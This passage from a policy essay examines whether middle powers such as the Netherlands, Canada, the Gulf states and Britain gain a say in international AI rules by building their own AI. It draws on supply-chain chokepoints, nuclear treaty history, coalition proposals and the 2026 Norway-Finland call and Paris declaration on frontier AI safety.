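
Dutch diplomats have had more influence in military AI, where they started the REAIM summits and chaired the UN experts' talks on autonomous weapons. No public evidence links ASML to either.

Winter-Levy and his colleagues still consider control of a supply-chain chokepoint valuable in almost every future they examine. It would matter most if AI progressed quickly and the best models stayed far ahead of cheap alternatives. The United States would then have the ability and incentive to ration access, but would hesitate to cut off a country whose machines it could not replace. The Netherlands was under pressure over its sales to China and was not bargaining for access to models, so its experience doesn't refute this.

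But a say in the rules would probably require a more aggressive threat, such as withholding machines from the factories that make America's chips. ASML would lose sales, and the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defense. A blog post by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, goes further. It argues that allies should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington denies them frontier AI, though it accepts that governments are far from considering this today. Even a country that makes important machines would gain little leverage from such threats if nobody believed them.

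### Public money in the Gulf and Canada

The Gulf states have made the largest promises. When Trump visited in May 2025, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar pledged about $2 trillion in AI-related investments, according to oiip. Saudi Arabia plans to spend $18 billion on data centers that would draw 1.8 gigawatts by 2030. The Emirates are planning a campus of up to 5 gigawatts, the largest such project outside the United States. It will host several American cloud companies.

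A rule did change in the Gulf states' favor. In the week of Trump's visit, the Commerce Department announced the end of Biden's worldwide rules on chip access, two days before companies had to start complying. The rules would have limited how many advanced chips the Gulf could buy. The pledges may have helped, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard against the rules. But the rules were about who could buy chips, so scrapping them gave the Gulf states no say in how anyone develops or uses AI. The Emirates' Falcon series of AI models, one of which briefly topped a public ranking of open models in 2023, played no visible part in the change.

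Canada's program is more modest. In its 2024 budget the government set aside C$2 billion for AI computing capacity, and that December it promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses but is not at the frontier. By oiip's count, the only leading model from outside the United States and China belongs to France's Mistral. Canada's spending does not appear to have changed any international rule, but the program is young, so this is weak evidence about what it might achieve later.

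Canada's influence has come mainly from researchers and diplomacy. Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. He built his reputation at a university in Montreal, with the help of public research grants, long before the Canadian government had a policy on sovereign AI.

A national developer can also lead its government to oppose AI rules. This may have happened in France, which had high hopes for Mistral and opposed binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

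### Products that carry their makers' choices

When a Canadian clinic uses an American chatbot, a company in California has already decided which questions about drugs the chatbot will answer and how cautiously, and Canada had no say. Across all the chatbots used in schools, in offices and on phones, such decisions could matter more than a summit declaration, so this part of Clifford's argument is the most convincing.

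A country can spread its approach through products other than frontier AI. India built public systems for digital identity and payments, and the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) reports that India is now selling this "India stack" in other markets. Governments that adopt it also adopt Indian decisions about how people prove who they are. The British institute's testing tools have spread similarly, but on a smaller scale.

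A government that mainly wants to control how AI treats its own citizens can also adapt an open model. According to oiip, open models now catch up with closed ones in three to six months, and adapting one costs far less than training a frontier model from scratch. The Canadian clinic could use a model that Canadian doctors had adjusted and tested. The clinic would still depend on an American or Chinese company to release the next version, and the leading American companies are working together to stop rivals from copying their models. To spread its choices abroad, Canada would need a product that foreigners preferred to the American and Chinese ones, and neither Cohere nor Falcon has become such a product.

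### Having something to give up

Suppose the United States and China were negotiating a limit on training frontier models. A third country would have something to offer only if it had a serious project of its own that it could agree to stop. The United States and China would then have to listen, because a limit that left out a third developer might not hold.

Nuclear history partly supports the argument that middle powers need their own AI to be heard. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, and in 1963 it negotiated the partial ban on nuclear tests alongside the United States and the Soviet Union. It is unlikely to have had that role without its own bombs. But each new nuclear power gained the ability to undermine the talks as well as a place in them. France, which first tested a bomb in 1960, refused to join the ban and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

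Ireland influenced the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty without having nuclear weapons. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing the UN to stop their spread, and in 1961 the General Assembly approved an Irish resolution without opposition. That campaign led to the treaty, but the superpowers wrote most of the text, so Ireland had more influence over the treaty's subject than over its terms.

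No middle power now has an AI project that it could trade in this way. If France offered to pause Mistral's work, American and Chinese developers would lose a minor competitor and have little reason to do anything in return. If a country started a project just to bargain it away, other governments would also learn that building frontier AI is how to get attention.

### Joining a race in order to restrain it

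Clifford expected most advanced economies to adopt much of his plan soon, so he concluded that Britain had to "go further". If every government reasons this way, they all spend more, and few improve their position relative to the others. This is the main objection to the participation argument, whose proponents treat the competition as unavoidable while recommending that each country add to it.

Advocates can answer, correctly, that Britain did not start the competition and cannot end it by abstaining. The June cutoff would have done just as much harm if nobody had called AI a race. But these points are a stronger case for spending on reliable access than for trying to build frontier AI.

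Middle powers that try to build frontier AI could also make AI more dangerous. In the 2013 model of teams racing to build AI, adding teams usually raised the chance of disaster. Forethought lists similar disadvantages of having more strong powers, including a higher risk of war, more pressure to hand control to unsafe AI, and more difficulty stopping the spread of biological weapons. It also lists advantages. Strong allies might press Washington and Beijing to slow down. The world would also depend less on the American political system, whose failure would hurt everyone if only the United States had advanced AI.

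A British or Canadian laboratory two years behind the frontier would probably add little to the danger of the race, since OpenAI would not skip a safety test for fear of it. But it would also give its government little say in international AI rules. The laboratory would bring the influence that advocates want only if it were close enough to the frontier to worry the leading companies, and it would then make the race worse.

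Complete independence in AI is impossible for nearly every country. Johannes Späth, who wrote the oiip study, describes a chain of near-monopolies running from rare earths to chips to data centers. The EU has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Some estimates put the number of people able to advance frontier models below 1,000, and each person takes roughly a decade to train. Späth concludes that governments can only choose between forms of "managed dependency", deciding which parts of the chain to secure and which to leave to others. He thinks most states are making a mistake by chasing frontier models.

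Supporters of sovereign AI mostly accept this now. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends, among other approaches, specializing in one part of the supply chain or aligning with one of the two AI superpowers. Chatham House concedes that superpower dominance will constrain middle powers' ambitions, but still thinks they can gain "durable influence over the global trajectory of AI". Specializing could plausibly give them that influence. Aligning with a superpower may secure a supply of models, but it leaves a country less room to disagree about rules.

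### Influence from bringing people together

*Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School, proposes a different route. Its author and colleagues reviewed 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the UN, the OECD, ASEAN and the African Union. They found that the documents mostly agree on what AI rules should achieve and differ on how to achieve it. The researchers had expected to find rival blocs.

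The essay's main example is transparency. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to consider whether AI is appropriate before anyone uses it and to keep the final say. ASEAN wants organizations to tell people when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. The essay treats these safeguards as functionally equivalent, so governments could recognize one another's without passing identical laws. On this view, influence goes to whoever hosts the discussions and drafts the first text. The OECD's 2019 principles were non-binding, but the G20 later endorsed them and national strategies now refer to them.

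The examples differ more than the essay suggests. Under ASEAN's approach, a woman whose bank used AI to reject her loan application would be told that it had, but under APEC's she might never find out. Signing a document that sets out broad aims also commits a country to little. Still, the OECD principles became a common reference without a leading AI developer's backing, and India, as host, moved the AI summits toward access and development. Hosts have been much less successful at getting the United States or China to accept limits.

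### Building a frontier model together

If no middle power can afford to build frontier AI alone, several might share the cost. Carney made the broader point at Davos that investing in resilience together is cheaper than each country building its own fortress. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom to choose.

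A joint project that could keep up with the American AI laboratories might cost about $500 billion over four years. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could afford that together, but they would be paying for a model with no obvious customers. The project would also need millions of American-designed chips and, at least at first, American AI tools to write its code, and the US government could withhold both.

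Europe's record so far is not encouraging. The EU committed €20 billion to a group of very large AI data centers, but after repeated delays, it had not opened the bidding by mid-2026.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware as a cheaper alternative to the American and Chinese systems. It would work only if a coalition of middle powers agreed on standards for buying and using AI and pooled their purchasing power. That condition reverses the participation argument, because the countries would have to agree on common rules first and the technology would follow.

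### Pressing the leaders to slow down

Middle powers have also tried to restrain the leaders in AI directly. At a private G7 lunch with Trump and other leaders in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada agreed, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), but nothing binding came of it.

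By September some governments had stopped waiting for Washington. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Carney about a plan for regulating AI. Within ten minutes Carney replied: "Of course. We're in." Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Støre explained the initiative partly as a response to the race frame, saying he heard Trump arguing that "the only thing that matters is beating China in the competition".

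On September 21, Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the Finnish president's website. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. The signatories asked for mandatory testing of models before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

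The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, describes this as a call for binding measures. The text is softer, a request for companies to develop the safety protocols and for states only to "explore" an institution. But it goes further than any AI summit declaration, and neither Norway nor Finland has a frontier developer. The original list was not only Western, since it includes Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the Emirates. Britain and France, which host two of the best-known laboratories outside the United States and China, were not on it.

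France led the next step, a declaration it signed on November 9 with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The companies accepted independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities.

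Leading American companies made voluntary promises to a group of middle powers that did not include the United States, though Google, Meta and xAI were not among the first signatories. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere signed, but so did companies from countries whose governments did not. This gives little sign that France and Canada needed to have their own AI developers in order to organize the declaration.

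Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. The Paris declaration partly supports this, because companies signed it as equals of the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

None of this puts much pressure on Washington or Beijing. A more drastic proposal would have middle powers sign a treaty to prevent superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider kept pursuing dangerous research, the penalties would rise to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defense. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population.

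The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia would easily meet the economic threshold but not the population one, because they have only about 9% of the world's people. The coalition would also need India or several other large developing countries, which have mostly asked for more access to AI. The United States could put pressure on members one at a time, as it did with the Netherlands over chipmaking machines. A threat of force against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous and hard to believe. The treaty's strength is that it would use what middle powers already have, such as markets and chip equipment, so none of them would have to build a frontier model.

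### Using, testing and building

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all participation in AI as one activity. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in a different race, to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns against building domestic models at all costs, because it means spending scarce time and money on a part of the industry with low margins and few winners. He recommends importing the best AI through several separate deals, backed by less advanced models at home.

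A country that uses frontier AI heavily gains some leverage over the companies that develop it. Forethought points out that these companies would lose more if they had to cut the country off, which gives them a reason to lobby Washington on its behalf. But a cutoff would also hurt the country more. If British hospitals relied on an American model, they would want their government to avoid a quarrel with the United States, whatever the government's views on international rules.

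Testing AI models has given middle powers the most influence over AI safety for the least money, but it depends on the consent of companies and the American government. A state needs skilled people and computing power for this work, but not a leading AI company of its own, which might make foreign companies less willing to show the state their unreleased models.

For a middle power, the main benefit of building a frontier model is protection against losing access to American ones. If the United States permanently cut off its allies, a country with its own model would suffer less, and governments that expect this may reasonably decide to pay for one. They should compare the cost with that of adapting open models, which would be less capable but would keep hospitals and ministries running. Either option would protect a country against the next cutoff, but would give the United States or China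 little reason to accept a rule it did not want.
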